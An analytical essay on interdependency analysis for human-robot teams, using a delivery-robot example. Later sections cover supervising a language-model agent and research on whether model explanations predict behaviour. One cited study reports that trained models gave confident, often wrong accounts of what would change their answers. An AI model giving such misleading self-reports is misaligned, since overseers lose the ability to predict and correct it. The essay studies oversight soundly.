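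The tree should get the usual code review, even with a score of 1, because reviewers can read every branch. But reading the branches won't reveal a situation the experts forgot, so the developers should also have to answer the questions about samples. A rule that stops the robot whenever someone presses the emergency button needs no sample and scores 0.

A payoff table gives the value of each outcome for every combination of the two sides' choices. In noughts and crosses the payoffs are exact, because the rules determine who wins. On the delivery mission, a developer has to estimate how bad it would be to meet a thief in a side street, and another developer might choose a different number. Nagy counts this estimate as an approximation, so a function that uses the table to decide scores 1.

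The same reasoning applies to a lot of ordinary software. Nagy's examples of approximation include calculating a travel time from an average speed. A strict grader could add the satellite-positioning routine, since many receivers use an approximate formula to correct for the atmosphere's effect on the signal. If nearly everything scores 1, the test no longer helps an evaluator decide where to look. Evaluators could sensibly count an approximation only if a plausible error in it could change an action that affects safety.

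A general-purpose language model clearly scores 2, because its developers train it on a sample of text and often on approximations, such as machine-written examples. The score isn't much help, however, because the test grades functions and one model may perform a dozen. Suppose the planner used a language model to summarise police reports, suggest routes, explain the chosen route to the user and send the waypoints to the robots. Each job would need its own row, since a clumsy summary and a wrong waypoint have different consequences. Ordinary code could send the waypoints, but it would struggle to summarise a rambling police report.

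Separate rows can hide that all four jobs rely on one model, so the analyst should label the rows that share a model. If the model misreads a report about a closed bridge, it may suggest a route over the bridge and then give the user a convincing explanation based on the same mistake. An update from the model's supplier could also alter all four functions at once. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* includes supply-chain changes among the ways AI differs from conventional software. The list should also cover every command the model can issue, including those outside its intended jobs. If it has permission to send waypoints before the mission, it may also be able to replace them while the robots are walking.

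### Errors inherited from upstream

Nagy and Miller's table lists two optimisers after the random forest. A greedy search, which takes the best-looking option at each step, generates candidate pairs of robots and routes. The non-linear optimiser then finds the combinations most likely to succeed. Nagy and Miller note that each is an algorithm but not machine learning and needs "no special attention". At the same symposium, Nagy and Sivapragasam included the non-linear optimiser among the planner's AI technologies.

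The note is reasonable as a comment on the code, which engineers can review in the usual way. It is a mistake as a comment on the whole function, because the optimisers work with probabilities that come partly from the random forest. Take two routes with two legs each, where the chance of success on a route is the product of the chances on its legs:

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Calculated chance | True chance |
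|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.93, estimated by the random forest | 0.902 | 0.776 |

The simulations had no data for the second leg of route B, so the random forest estimated 0.93. The true figure is 0.80, because a street market fills the road that day. Because of this error, the optimiser chooses the worse route, even though it multiplies and compares the figures correctly and a code review would find nothing wrong with it.

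The user has to approve the route and may notice that one figure is an estimate, if the screen makes this clear. But the greedy search can remove a route before the user sees it, so if the random forest underestimated the safety of a leg, the best route might be missing from the user's list.

Optimisation also makes errors worse when the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten routes each have a true chance of success of 0.85, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, independently of the others. The optimiser picks the highest estimate. The probability that at least one estimate is too high is 1,023 in 1,024, so the user will almost always see 0.90 for a route whose true chance is 0.85. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

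Nagy and Sivapragasam's procedure could miss these problems. They recommend checking the data that enter an AI Type function for faults such as corrupted messages, but they don't ask for the same check on ordinary code that receives the function's output. Even the satellite-positioning routine, which scores 0, is affected, because it follows waypoints from a planner that relies on machine learning and will follow bad waypoints as accurately as good ones.

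An analyst can deal with this by adding a column for inputs that come from an AI Type, directly or through other functions. This column alone would soon mark most of the robot's functions, so the analyst also needs to test whether an upstream error could change anything important. Route B stays ahead as long as its second leg has a chance above about 0.88, which is 0.855 divided by 0.97. If trials show that the random forest's estimates are reliably within 0.03 of the truth, the choice of Route B is sound. An error of 0.06 would reverse that choice, and the optimiser should then get the same attention as the random forest.

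## Assessing what each performer can do and how each can help the other

After listing the functions, the analyst works out who can do each one and who could help. Johnson and colleagues base this assessment on capacity, which is everything an individual needs to do an activity competently alone. Their example is a robot that fetches a can of soda. The robot needs skills, such as planning a path to the refrigerator, avoiding obstacles and opening the door. It needs to know where the refrigerator is and which can to pick up. It also needs enough battery charge and time. A robot with every skill still lacks the capacity if its battery will die on the way back, or if someone wants the soda within 30 seconds and the robot is too slow.

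An individual who has all the capacity an activity requires is independent, and one who lacks part of it is dependent. Both terms apply to one activity in one context. The delivery network might be independent at recognising the recipient on a bright afternoon but dependent in the rain at dusk, so the analyst has to record the conditions along with the grade.

Interdependence concerns the relationships between parties who share an activity. A cargo wagon can't move by itself, and an engine has nowhere to put cargo. Coupling them solves both problems, but it's necessary only if somebody wants to move cargo, because otherwise the engine can leave without the wagon.

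The wagon's need for the engine is hard interdependence, because the activity can't go ahead without it. Interdependence is soft when the performer could manage alone but help would make the work more reliable, efficient or robust. A teammate might mention running late, warn someone to watch their step or point out that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that good and great teams often differ in how well they manage this optional help, but they give no measurements. An analyst can usually tell the two forms apart by asking what would happen without the help.

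Each remedy can create further needs. A blind person has to control a guide dog, for example, only because they use one. When designers ask a user to confirm the robot's match, the user needs a picture, sending it requires a radio link, and the robot needs a rule for what to do if the link drops. If an analyst adds the user without adding rows for these new needs, the analysis will understate what relying on the user requires.

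### Building the table

The table's left side lists the tasks, the subtasks and the capacities that each subtask requires, including what someone has to sense, interpret, decide and do. In the performer and supporting columns to the right, each column can stand for a named individual, a category or a role. The analyst colours the cells in these columns, and the same four colours have different meanings in the two kinds:

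| Colour | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but with less than perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Provides help that the task requires |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

As a performer, a robot is green if it can navigate an office unaided, yellow if it sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug, orange if it can lift only 50 pounds and the load is heavier, and red if it has no way to open a door. As a supporter, a person who helps to identify mugs is yellow, a person who takes some of the weight is orange, and a robot that finds the shortest route much faster than a person could is green.

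Anyone who skims the table for green cells will misread it. A green supporter offers only a convenience, while an orange one is indispensable. A red supporter is harmless beside a green performer, who doesn't need help. The colours make sense only in pairs, and the guidelines that Johnson and colleagues give for reading them lead to roughly these results:

| Performer | Supporting team member | What the pair means |
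|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | The performer works alone |
| Green or yellow | Green | Optional help could save time or effort |
| Yellow | Yellow | Optional help could prevent or correct mistakes |
| Yellow | Red | The performer will sometimes fail and this teammate can't help |
| Orange or red | Orange | Help is required |
| Orange or red | Red | These two can't do the task in this arrangement |

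An analyst might fill in the table for the package handover as follows. The user is far away and sees only what the robot's camera sends.

| Capacity | Robot performs | User supports | User performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a picture of the person | Yellow | Red | Red | Orange |
| Recognise the recipient | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Hold out the package | Green | Red | Red | Orange |
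| Notice a wrong match and stop the arms | Red | Orange | Orange | Orange |

The recognition row is yellow throughout because the network and the user both make mistakes and each might catch some of the other's. Nagy and Miller's version always makes the robot the performer, so it would omit the last two columns. That would leave out a design in which the user looks for the recipient and the network points out faces the user has overlooked.

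The bottom row is separate because helping with an action and stopping it are different capacities. The user can't help the robot extend its arms but may be able to stop them. Without that row, the red cell under "user supports" for holding out the package would make it look as if the user had nothing to contribute at the most dangerous moment.

These grades also depend on how far the design has progressed. In Johnson and colleagues' table for a remotely operated robot, the operator could see an object only because the team had already built a basic video screen. Before that, the cell would have been red. The analyst should therefore date the table and recolour it whenever the equipment changes.

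The colours grade capacity but don't show authority, which matters a great deal to a safety evaluator. Johnson and colleagues accept that a relationship may exist because of a rule, such as a permission or a prohibition, as well as because of a gap in someone's capacity. A robot may have to wait for approval even when the network could recognise the recipient perfectly well. A network that must wait for approval and one that can act without it may therefore have identical cells. The Navy's version needs another column for who has the authority to begin, approve or stop each action.

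### A robot that asks whether it can drive through

Johnson and colleagues give a small example from Terrence Fong's robot-control system. A robot can avoid obstacles by itself but is not fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle is passable, so it is rated yellow as a performer for the capacity of interpreting the obstacle. The operator is rated yellow as a supporter because they can make that judgment more reliable.

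The designer decides from that pair of colours to support the operator's help, then works out what this requires. The operator has to see the obstacle, the answer has to change what the robot does, and the robot has to ask before it drives on. Fong met these requirements with a handheld device that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. The interdependence is soft because the robot could go ahead without an answer. If Fong had kept the same device but programmed the robot to stop and wait, the operator would have been required in every uncertain case.

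The yellow cell in the operator's column describes what the operator could contribute, but the actual contribution may be much smaller. Suppose that the robot meets 100 obstacles and would misjudge ten of them alone. It is uncertain about 15, including six of those ten, and asks the operator about each. An operator who answers all 15 questions correctly prevents six mistakes. The other four remain because the robot was confident and didn't ask. If the operator correctly answers only ten questions in time, including four about obstacles the robot would misjudge, the operator prevents four mistakes and six remain. To estimate how much the operator helps, an analyst therefore needs to know how well the robot recognises its own uncertainty.

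### Counting the paths

The table also shows how many ways the team has of completing a task. Consider three capacities in the handover:

1. Either the network or the user can recognise the recipient.
2. Only the robot can hold out the package.
3. Either a sensor in the robot's gripper or the user can tell when the recipient has taken hold.

A path is one choice of performer for each capacity, so there are 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 paths. All four use the robot's arms, which are a single point of failure. Nagy's contract advice is for developers to describe multiple paths where they exist, and this count is a simple way to do that.

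A designer can respond to the single point of failure by adding another performer, such as a second arm with its own motor. If that is impractical, the designer can spend the money on making the one performer more reliable. The designer could also remove the need to extend an arm by having the robot carry the package in a compartment that the recipient opens. If none of these is feasible, the designer should at least decide what the robot will do if its arms jam while it is handing over a hazardous package in a crowd.

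Path counts are a poor measure of reliability, however. Suppose that every performer succeeds 90 percent of the time, that failures are independent, and that someone always notices a failure soon enough for the other performer to take over. A capacity with two performers then succeeds 99 percent of the time. The results for the whole handover are:

| Design | Paths | Chance of completing the handover |
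|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 88.2% |
| A third performer for recognition | 6 | 89.0% |
| The same arms, improved to 95 percent | 4 | 93.1% |
| A second performer for holding out the package | 8 | 97.0% |

Improving the arms adds no paths, but it helps far more than adding a third way to recognise the recipient. The assumptions are also generous. The user appears in three of the four paths, so if the radio link fails, only one path is left.

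A shared helper causes another difficulty. *Interdependence design principles in practice*, a 2022 article from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, gives the example of a person who can help either of two colleagues carry something, but probably not both at once. The two delivery robots must reach the recipient at the same time, so they may both ask the same user for confirmation at once. If each check takes 20 seconds, one robot waits 40 seconds in front of a recipient who may leave. Separate rows for the two robots would each list the user as available and wouldn't show this conflict.

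For a safety evaluator, the biggest problem is that an alternative performer and a check look the same in the table. Suppose the network wrongly accepts 2 percent of strangers, the user wrongly accepts 5 percent, and their mistakes are independent. The network recognises the real recipient 90 percent of the time, and the user does so 95 percent of the time. The result depends on how the designer combines their answers:

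| Rule for releasing the package | Strangers who would receive it | Real recipients who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Either one accepts | 6.9% | 99.5% |
| Both accept | 0.1% | 85.5% |

The first rule provides two paths through the recognition step but makes a wrong delivery more likely than with the network alone. The second provides only one path, which needs both performers, and makes a wrong delivery much rarer. A robotics team trying to finish a task would often prefer the first rule. The Navy wants the second, so a contractor who reports a large number of paths hasn't shown that the function is safer.

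Joint activity graphs, the subject of the 2022 article, can make the distinction explicit. A joint activity graph is a version of the task breakdown that software agents can execute. Each activity in it has a list of smaller activities, inputs, outputs, links that carry data between them, and a function that combines the results of the smaller activities. The designer could use that function to specify whether one acceptance is enough. The graph does not specify who does each activity, so that the agents can decide this as conditions change.

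### The dispute over levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues write that the identification stage only lists the available options, so the designer still has to choose a performer once the table is finished. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich presented the method in 2017 as an alternative to allocating functions by level of automation. The best-known scale of such levels is Sheridan and Verplank's, which has ten.

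Johnson and colleagues had been making this case for several years. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* objects that function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation all rely on levels of autonomy to judge machines and divide up tasks. The 2014 paper adds that the best performer for a task may change with the situation. Adaptive systems deal with this by switching levels while they run, but then their designers have to know what to change, when, and how it will affect everything else. The paper also borrows a point from the organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow, that if designers take the assignment of tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated" on paper but remain in practice. For example, assigning recognition to the network and approval to the user doesn't get a clear picture to the user in time.

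The Navy researchers nevertheless use the table to allocate functions. Miller and Nagy want to move functions into less autonomous control categories, which are themselves levels of a sort, so they use a method that its inventors offered as a replacement for levels to get from one level to another. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because somebody eventually has to decide who recognises the recipient, and Johnson and colleagues object to designers who make that decision and consider the work finished. The Navy's use is reasonable if the analyst completes the rest of the table before naming a category. The critics' objection does apply to an analyst who starts with the programme's preferred category and then looks for a user to justify it.

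Sheridan concedes much in his own defence of levels of automation. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the levels used for automated cars, quote his 2018 explanation that he never meant levels to be "a prescription for designing automation". He named the US road-safety regulator's car categories as a key example of levels that don't suit their context. This leaves levels as a vocabulary for discussing automation, a use compatible with interdependency analysis.

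David Kaber, an industrial engineer who has developed levels of automation himself, goes further in defending them. Two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, report his arguments in their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, but he finds levels handy and wants to keep them until there is a suitable replacement. He would rather make them more detailed by describing how people are likely to respond to each level. He also cites the car industry's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful.

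Jamieson and Skraaning, who run experiments in realistic simulators of complex plants, doubt that more detail will help. They examine a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that found that the degree of automation predicts people's performance. Only four of the 18 included participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning compare those four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators. As automation increased, routine performance improved in one of the five studies, declined in one and showed no consistent trend in three. These results are enough to make an engineer wary of applying findings from students to a weapon, but five studies are too few to establish that levels of automation have no effect in complex work, and a small experiment can easily miss a real trend.

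Reports from industry also cast doubt on levels of automation. A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had defined cockpit automation as a fixed series of levels and later revised their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. Four such features, each on or off, give 16 combinations, and no single ranking puts them all in a sensible order. A speaker at a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, whose technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels of automation, asked whether anybody present found them useful, and nobody did. The airline evidence is stronger because it comes from companies that had tried levels in operation.

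None of this evidence favours interdependency analysis in particular. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that models built around a single idea, such as teamwork or trust, can also restrict a designer's choices, and coactive design is open to that objection. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists another complaint about levels, that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. The interdependency table doesn't either, because it names the performer of each task, and the person who presses "approve" may not be the one who is responsible for a wrong delivery.

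Mica Endsley, a specialist in how operators keep track of a situation, treats the level of automation as one of several design choices. Her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes levels ranging from manual work through help with carrying out actions, help with decisions and supervisory control to full automation. Designers also have to choose which functions to automate and when. Endsley argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to.

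This is a serious problem for a table that the analyst colours one cell at a time. Suppose improvements to the robot turn the rows for steering, walking and timing green. The user's cell for recognition stays yellow because neither the user nor the screen has changed. Yet the user now has little to do for most of the mission and may be paying less attention when the network needs help. Choosing an overall level of automation at least prompts the designer to consider that effect. The evidence for the effect is mixed, though. In Jamieson and Skraaning's study, the nuclear operators had better situation awareness at higher levels of automation.

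*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) later recommended using levels of automation while designers are still forming a concept, to identify feasible divisions of work. It recommended coactive design for the detailed stage, when there are data on what each party can do, and again when testers have a prototype. This order is practical, but choosing a level early can rule out good designs before anyone considers them. For example, a team that settles on "the robot proposes and the user approves" may never consider having the user search with the network's help. A rough table with a few rows takes an afternoon and could accompany the first sketch.

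### What a sound allocation requires

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, list five requirements that don't depend on either side of the dispute:

1. Each party can perform every function it receives.
2. Each party can perform all its functions together.
3. The allocation works with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The allocation supports the work as it changes over time.
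5. The allocation results from deliberate design decisions.

The performer colours address the first requirement directly, and the table's interaction requirements address the third. The table is weak on the second, as in the example of the user who has to confirm two robots at once. An analyst can address this by adding up the time needed at the busiest moment down the user's column. The fourth requires separate grades for different conditions, such as daylight and dusk. The table helps with the fifth if the analyst records why the team chose one arrangement over another. A level of automation can also reflect a deliberate decision, but it provides no check on the other four requirements.

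As part of its safety reviews, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines how applicants divide functions between people and machines. Its guidance dates from 2012, but the main technical basis for allocation dates from 1983. Five of the commission's staff reviewed later research to see whether the guidance needs updating. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both is rarely yes, so most tasks are divided between people and machines.

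In October 2024, the commission proposed a rule for advanced reactors that would extend allocation beyond people and automation. Applicants would also have to identify safety functions that depend on passive features, such as cooling by natural circulation, or on the reactor's physics. In many existing reactors, for instance, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, with no operator or computer involved.

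Even these functions can depend on people, since a maintenance worker who leaves a bypass valve closed can disable passive cooling. An allocation that only assigns cooling to natural circulation would leave out the worker, but an interdependency table could include maintenance as required support. Dickerson and colleagues also cite work by commission staff who think a simple division between human and machine is inadequate for shared tasks. Their example is a computerised procedure that gathers and evaluates information but still needs an operator's oversight. The regulators are therefore keeping function allocation and adding some of the relationships that coactive designers care about.

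### Whether two analysts would agree

Nagy and Miller concede that analysts assign the colours by judgment. A network that recognises the recipient 97 percent of the time is yellow, because Johnson and colleagues reserve green for performers with no shortfall in reliability. But one analyst could rate a network that succeeds 60 percent of the time yellow and another could rate it orange, because Johnson and colleagues give no figure at which poor reliability becomes too little capacity for the task. Better data would help but may not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning that function allocation methods assume large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the new design, which "probably never will" exist. They use the warning against levels of automation, but it applies equally to the supporting column, where the analyst has to predict how much a particular user will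 help through a screen that nobody has built yet.

Other allocation methods have similar limitations. Dickerson and colleagues found that many of those published since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive. But Nagy claims that interdependency analysis is objective, and supporting that claim requires evidence that different analysts reach similar results. Johnson and colleagues describe no test in which two people coloured the same table independently, and no such test seems to have been published.

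Testing whether analysts colour the cells the same way would take little effort. Suppose two analysts each colour the same 20 cells and agree on 14, or 70 percent. Each makes 40 percent of the cells green, 40 percent yellow, 10 percent orange and 10 percent red. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 34 percent of the cells. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.70 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

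A programme office should also look at which six cells the analysts disagreed about. A dispute over whether the user could speed up route planning has little bearing on safety. But if one analyst colours the user's help with recognition yellow and the other colours it red, they disagree about whether the user can reduce wrong deliveries at all, and averaging the colours would hide that. The analysts should write down what each assumed about the picture, the time available and the user's training, and then test the assumption they differ on.

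## Observability, predictability and directability

A yellow cell in the user's column means that the user could catch some of the network's mistakes. To do so, the user has to see the relevant evidence, know what the robot is about to do and have a way to change it. Johnson and colleagues turn these needs into three properties. Each applies in both directions, because the robot may also depend on knowing what the user is doing:

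| Property | Meaning | What the user needs | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Team members can see and interpret each other's relevant state and knowledge | A view of the person the network has matched | A signal that somebody is at the screen |
| Predictability | Team members can foresee each other's actions well enough to rely on them | Knowledge that the robot will wait for an answer | An estimate of how long the user takes to answer |
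| Directability | Team members can influence what the others do | A way to refuse the match | An alarm that draws the user's attention |

Observability depends on the receiver as well as the sender. A robot that transmits its state in error codes is not observable to a user who can't read them.

Predictability can come from an agreement made in advance or from a model of how the other party behaves. A user might rely on a rule that a delivery robot never extends its arms without approval, or on having watched it make 50 deliveries. Such experience can go out of date. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), written for aviation, distinguishes automatic systems, which repeat predefined actions, from autonomous ones, which learn from feedback and become less deterministic over time.

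Directability covers suggestions and warnings as well as commands. If a robot warns its user that rain has blurred its camera, and the user checks the picture more carefully, the robot has directed the user. The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) describes a range from infrequent, coarse control to continuous, fine control. An emergency stop is at the coarse end and a joystick is at the fine end.

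Other work divides the subject differently. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) recounts that joint activity theory, from which coactive design grew, lists common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions) where Johnson and colleagues list observability. Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson give a longer list of eight characteristics, including knowledge of one's own limits. The shorter list of observability, predictability and directability is easier to use, but knowledge of one's own limits deserves a separate check, because a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask for help.

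### Terms that overlap with the three properties

*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) limits observability to what an agent is doing and how far it has got, while the broader concept of transparency also includes decisions about what to log for investigators to examine later. A complete log can make it easy to reconstruct an accident, even if the log didn't help anyone prevent it.

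An explainable system gives reasons for what it did. Johnson and colleagues treat confusion about why a robot made a decision as a problem of predictability, which is only partly right. If a robot turned left yesterday to avoid a parked van, knowing the reason helps the user predict its route today only if the user also knows whether the van is still there. A user can also predict a machine without an explanation, as most people do with a lift.

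*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) gives the standard definition of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements around them, understands what they mean and projects what will happen next. Good observability supports situation awareness but doesn't guarantee it, especially if the user is looking elsewhere. A user could have a perfect view of the robot's state and still not know that a football crowd is about to fill the street.

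Legibility is closer to predictability. Johnson and colleagues cite Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal. When a robot approaches one of two people standing side by side, the expected path is nearly straight, and for most of the way an observer can't tell which person it has chosen. A robot that swings wide towards one of them takes a less expected path but reveals its choice sooner. Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" for both. The difference matters for a handover because the user needs to know the robot's choice while there is still time to refuse it.

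Trust is an attitude that can be mistaken. A user may trust a robot after 20 good deliveries without being able to predict how it will behave in the rain. Questionnaires about how cooperative a machine seems measure attitudes of this kind, so high scores can't replace a test of whether users can observe, predict and direct what it does.

### Deriving a requirement

The analyst first chooses a form of help that the team wants to support, then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct, and by when. Fong's obstacle question depended on all three properties. The operator needed a picture to observe, the robot had to ask predictably before acting, and the answer had to change what the robot did.

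The deadline depends on the form of help. Take two ways of using the delivery robot's user, and assume that the picture takes half a second to reach the screen and a command takes half a second to return:

| | The user may stop the arms | The user must approve first |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the deadline | The arms take 4 seconds to extend | The recipient will wait 20 seconds |
| Delay in both directions | 1 second | 1 second |
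| Time for the arms to halt | 0.5 seconds | None, because they haven't moved |
| Time left for the user | 2.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

The same picture may be enough for the second design, where the user has 19 seconds to compare the face with a reference photograph and perhaps ask for another angle. It may be useless for the first, because in 2.5 seconds the user can do little more than react to something obviously wrong. The requirement therefore has to change. For instance, the robot might have to announce the match before its arms start to move.

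A single mechanism can satisfy several requirements. Johnson and colleagues note that periodic progress reports can show both where a task stands and when it is finished. They also expect the choice of mechanism to remain "more of an art than a science". The designer can use the analysis to check whether a mechanism is sufficient for the help they chose.

Observability, predictability and directability need only be sufficient, and Johnson and colleagues caution that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. If a 30-minute mission produces 300 alerts and each takes the user five seconds to dismiss, dismissing them all takes 25 minutes. Removing 280 trivial alerts would probably improve safety more than adding another camera. Too much directability is also a problem, because each extra control is one more that a user can press by mistake or an intruder can misuse. *AI Enabling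 Technologies* left open how much of each property different tasks require. Nobody has a general figure, so a design team has to find out by testing its own users on its own task.

### What happens when one property is missing

*Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short restatement of the approach, warns that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee effective teaming. An approve button with no evidence behind it is a clear example. A person still completes every command, but sees only a message that the network has found the recipient, with no picture to check. Because users can't tell false matches from correct ones, a user who approves 95 percent of these messages will let through about 95 percent of the false matches and block about 5 percent of the correct deliveries.

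A clear display does not help an operator who has no time to act on it. In the robotics competition that Johnson and colleagues entered, the organisers imposed a network delay of at least 500 milliseconds between each operator and a simulated humanoid robot. With that delay, an operator could contribute little to the robot's balance, however clear the display, so the team put a lot of effort into making the walking algorithm reliable.

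The team also found a case where only directability was missing. It had recorded a script that made the robot grasp and lift a hose. At first the robot played the script straight through, so the operator could not check the grasp. The team then let the operator step through the script with a preview of each action. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming, but could correct it only by aborting and recording the script again. The team then added controls to change, repeat or skip a step.

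A user who can stop a robot still needs to predict its movements. A robot that walks at 1.2 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in the two seconds that a user might need to notice a movement and halt it. If the screen shows the planned path, the user can press stop before the robot turns towards the road. Without the path, the user has to choose between reacting late and stopping the robot whenever it comes near a kerb. The user also needs to know what the robot will do when stopped, because the right decision depends on whether it would freeze in a traffic lane or back onto the pavement.

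### Whether timing is a fourth property

The argument for adding timing to the three properties is that a display, a plan and a stop button can nominally satisfy them and still leave the user unable to prevent anything. Checking the properties separately can also miss a delay, because each part of the system can meet its own specification while the whole is too slow. In the design where the user may stop the arms, one contractor might promise a picture within a second and another a command link that takes no more than a second. If the user needs 2.5 seconds to decide and the arms need half a second to halt, the total is 5 seconds, but the arms finish extending after 4.

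The argument against treating timing as a separate property is that each property already includes it when properly defined. A picture that arrives after the handover doesn't make the match usefully observable. Johnson and colleagues include "When is it relevant" among the questions their framework is meant to answer, and in Fong's system, if the operator took too long, the robot decided for itself.

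Both points are sound, and a separate deadline column in the table addresses both. The analyst writes down the last moment at which a change would still help, then adds up every delay before it. This is better than adding a fourth property called "timeliness", because a programme could claim to meet that property by describing its display as real-time. The column also suits the Navy's purpose, because the military standard's control categories depend partly on whether someone has time to intervene.

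### Language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions such as running a command or sending an email, receives the results and chooses again. Suppose a company uses one to handle invoices. The agent reads messages, updates records and pays suppliers while an employee supervises.

The AI system's actions are fairly easy to observe because the surrounding software can record each one, but its intentions are harder to observe. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents* describes agents built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so the software can display which intentions are pending or active and estimate progress. A language model can write a similar list of intentions but may not follow it.

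Many agents also produce a chain of thought, a written account of their reasoning on the way to an answer. Supervisors would like to use it to foresee what the agent will do, and researchers have a direct way to test whether explanations help with that. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in two phases. A model gives an answer y to an input x. The testers then change the question to make a new input, x′, and a predictor P guesses the model's new answer, first without the explanation e and then with it:

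- Phase 1: guess = P(x, y, x′)
- Phase 2: guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

If the predictor is right more often in phase 2, the explanation has made the model more predictable.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a related question. They used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions answered by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Human participants, who saw a sample of GPT-4's explanations, also predicted better with them. Chains of thought had no clear advantage over justifications that the models wrote after answering.

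The size of the gain should be treated with some caution. On one type of question, the weaker judge started at 40.5 percent, worse than a coin toss. Hong and Roth record separate figures for how often a judge guessed and how often its guesses were right, so part of the improvement may come from more guesses rather than better ones.

Later results were less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, helped five AI predictors of different strengths predict the models' behaviour. The original models' explanations did not help. After training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the models gave confident, specific and often wrong accounts of what would change their behaviour. Another group had reported a positive result that year, and different tasks may explain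 the disagreement.

Across these experiments, explanations helped most when the predictor knew least. It is unknown whether human experts resemble the strong AI predictors, but a company shouldn't assume that its best engineer will supervise an agent better after reading the agent's reasoning. It could check by running the two-phase test on that engineer with its own agent.

Such a test should count foreseen mistakes separately. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on training models to write more predictive reasoning, instructs its AI predictors not to assume that the model will answer correctly. People need the same advice, because if an agent handles 95 percent of invoices correctly, a supervisor who always expects the correct action will be right 95 percent of the time and foresee none of the errors.

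Long tasks are harder to predict. A supervisor who can foresee each step with 95 percent accuracy has only a 36 percent chance of foreseeing all of a 20-step task, if the chances are independent. For safety, it may be enough to know that the agent can't do certain things without asking, and ordinary software can enforce such an agreement. The payment system might reject any transfer above $500 that the employee hasn't approved. The employee then knows the largest possible single mistake, but 100 transfers of $499 would still cost $49,900, so the limit should also cover the daily total.

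The employee can direct the agent by typing a new instruction, but how the model will interpret it may also be hard to predict. Withdrawing the agent's permission to make payments is more dependable. Stopping the agent halfway through an update could leave the company's records inconsistent, so the designers need to decide where it can safely stop. They also need to plan for requests from the agent to the employee. If the agent asks for approval at 2 a.m. and nobody replies, it needs a rule for whether to treat silence as a refusal.

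### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law contains a similar set of requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. Developers have to enable the people responsible for oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

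| What the person must be able to do | Closest property |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies | Observability, with some predictability |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | None, since this concerns the person |
| Interpret its output correctly | Observability |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Directability |
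| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Directability |

The overlap is considerable, but predictability has no item of its own. A user may know that an image network performs badly in the rain and still not know whether this robot is about to extend its arms. The five items also run only from the person to the machine, and none includes a time limit. A designer could reasonably use the article to check whether an important human ability is missing, and interdependency analysis to work out what each ability requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the requirements as things overseers should be able to do, which suggests that a convincing test would include the overseers as well as the stop button.

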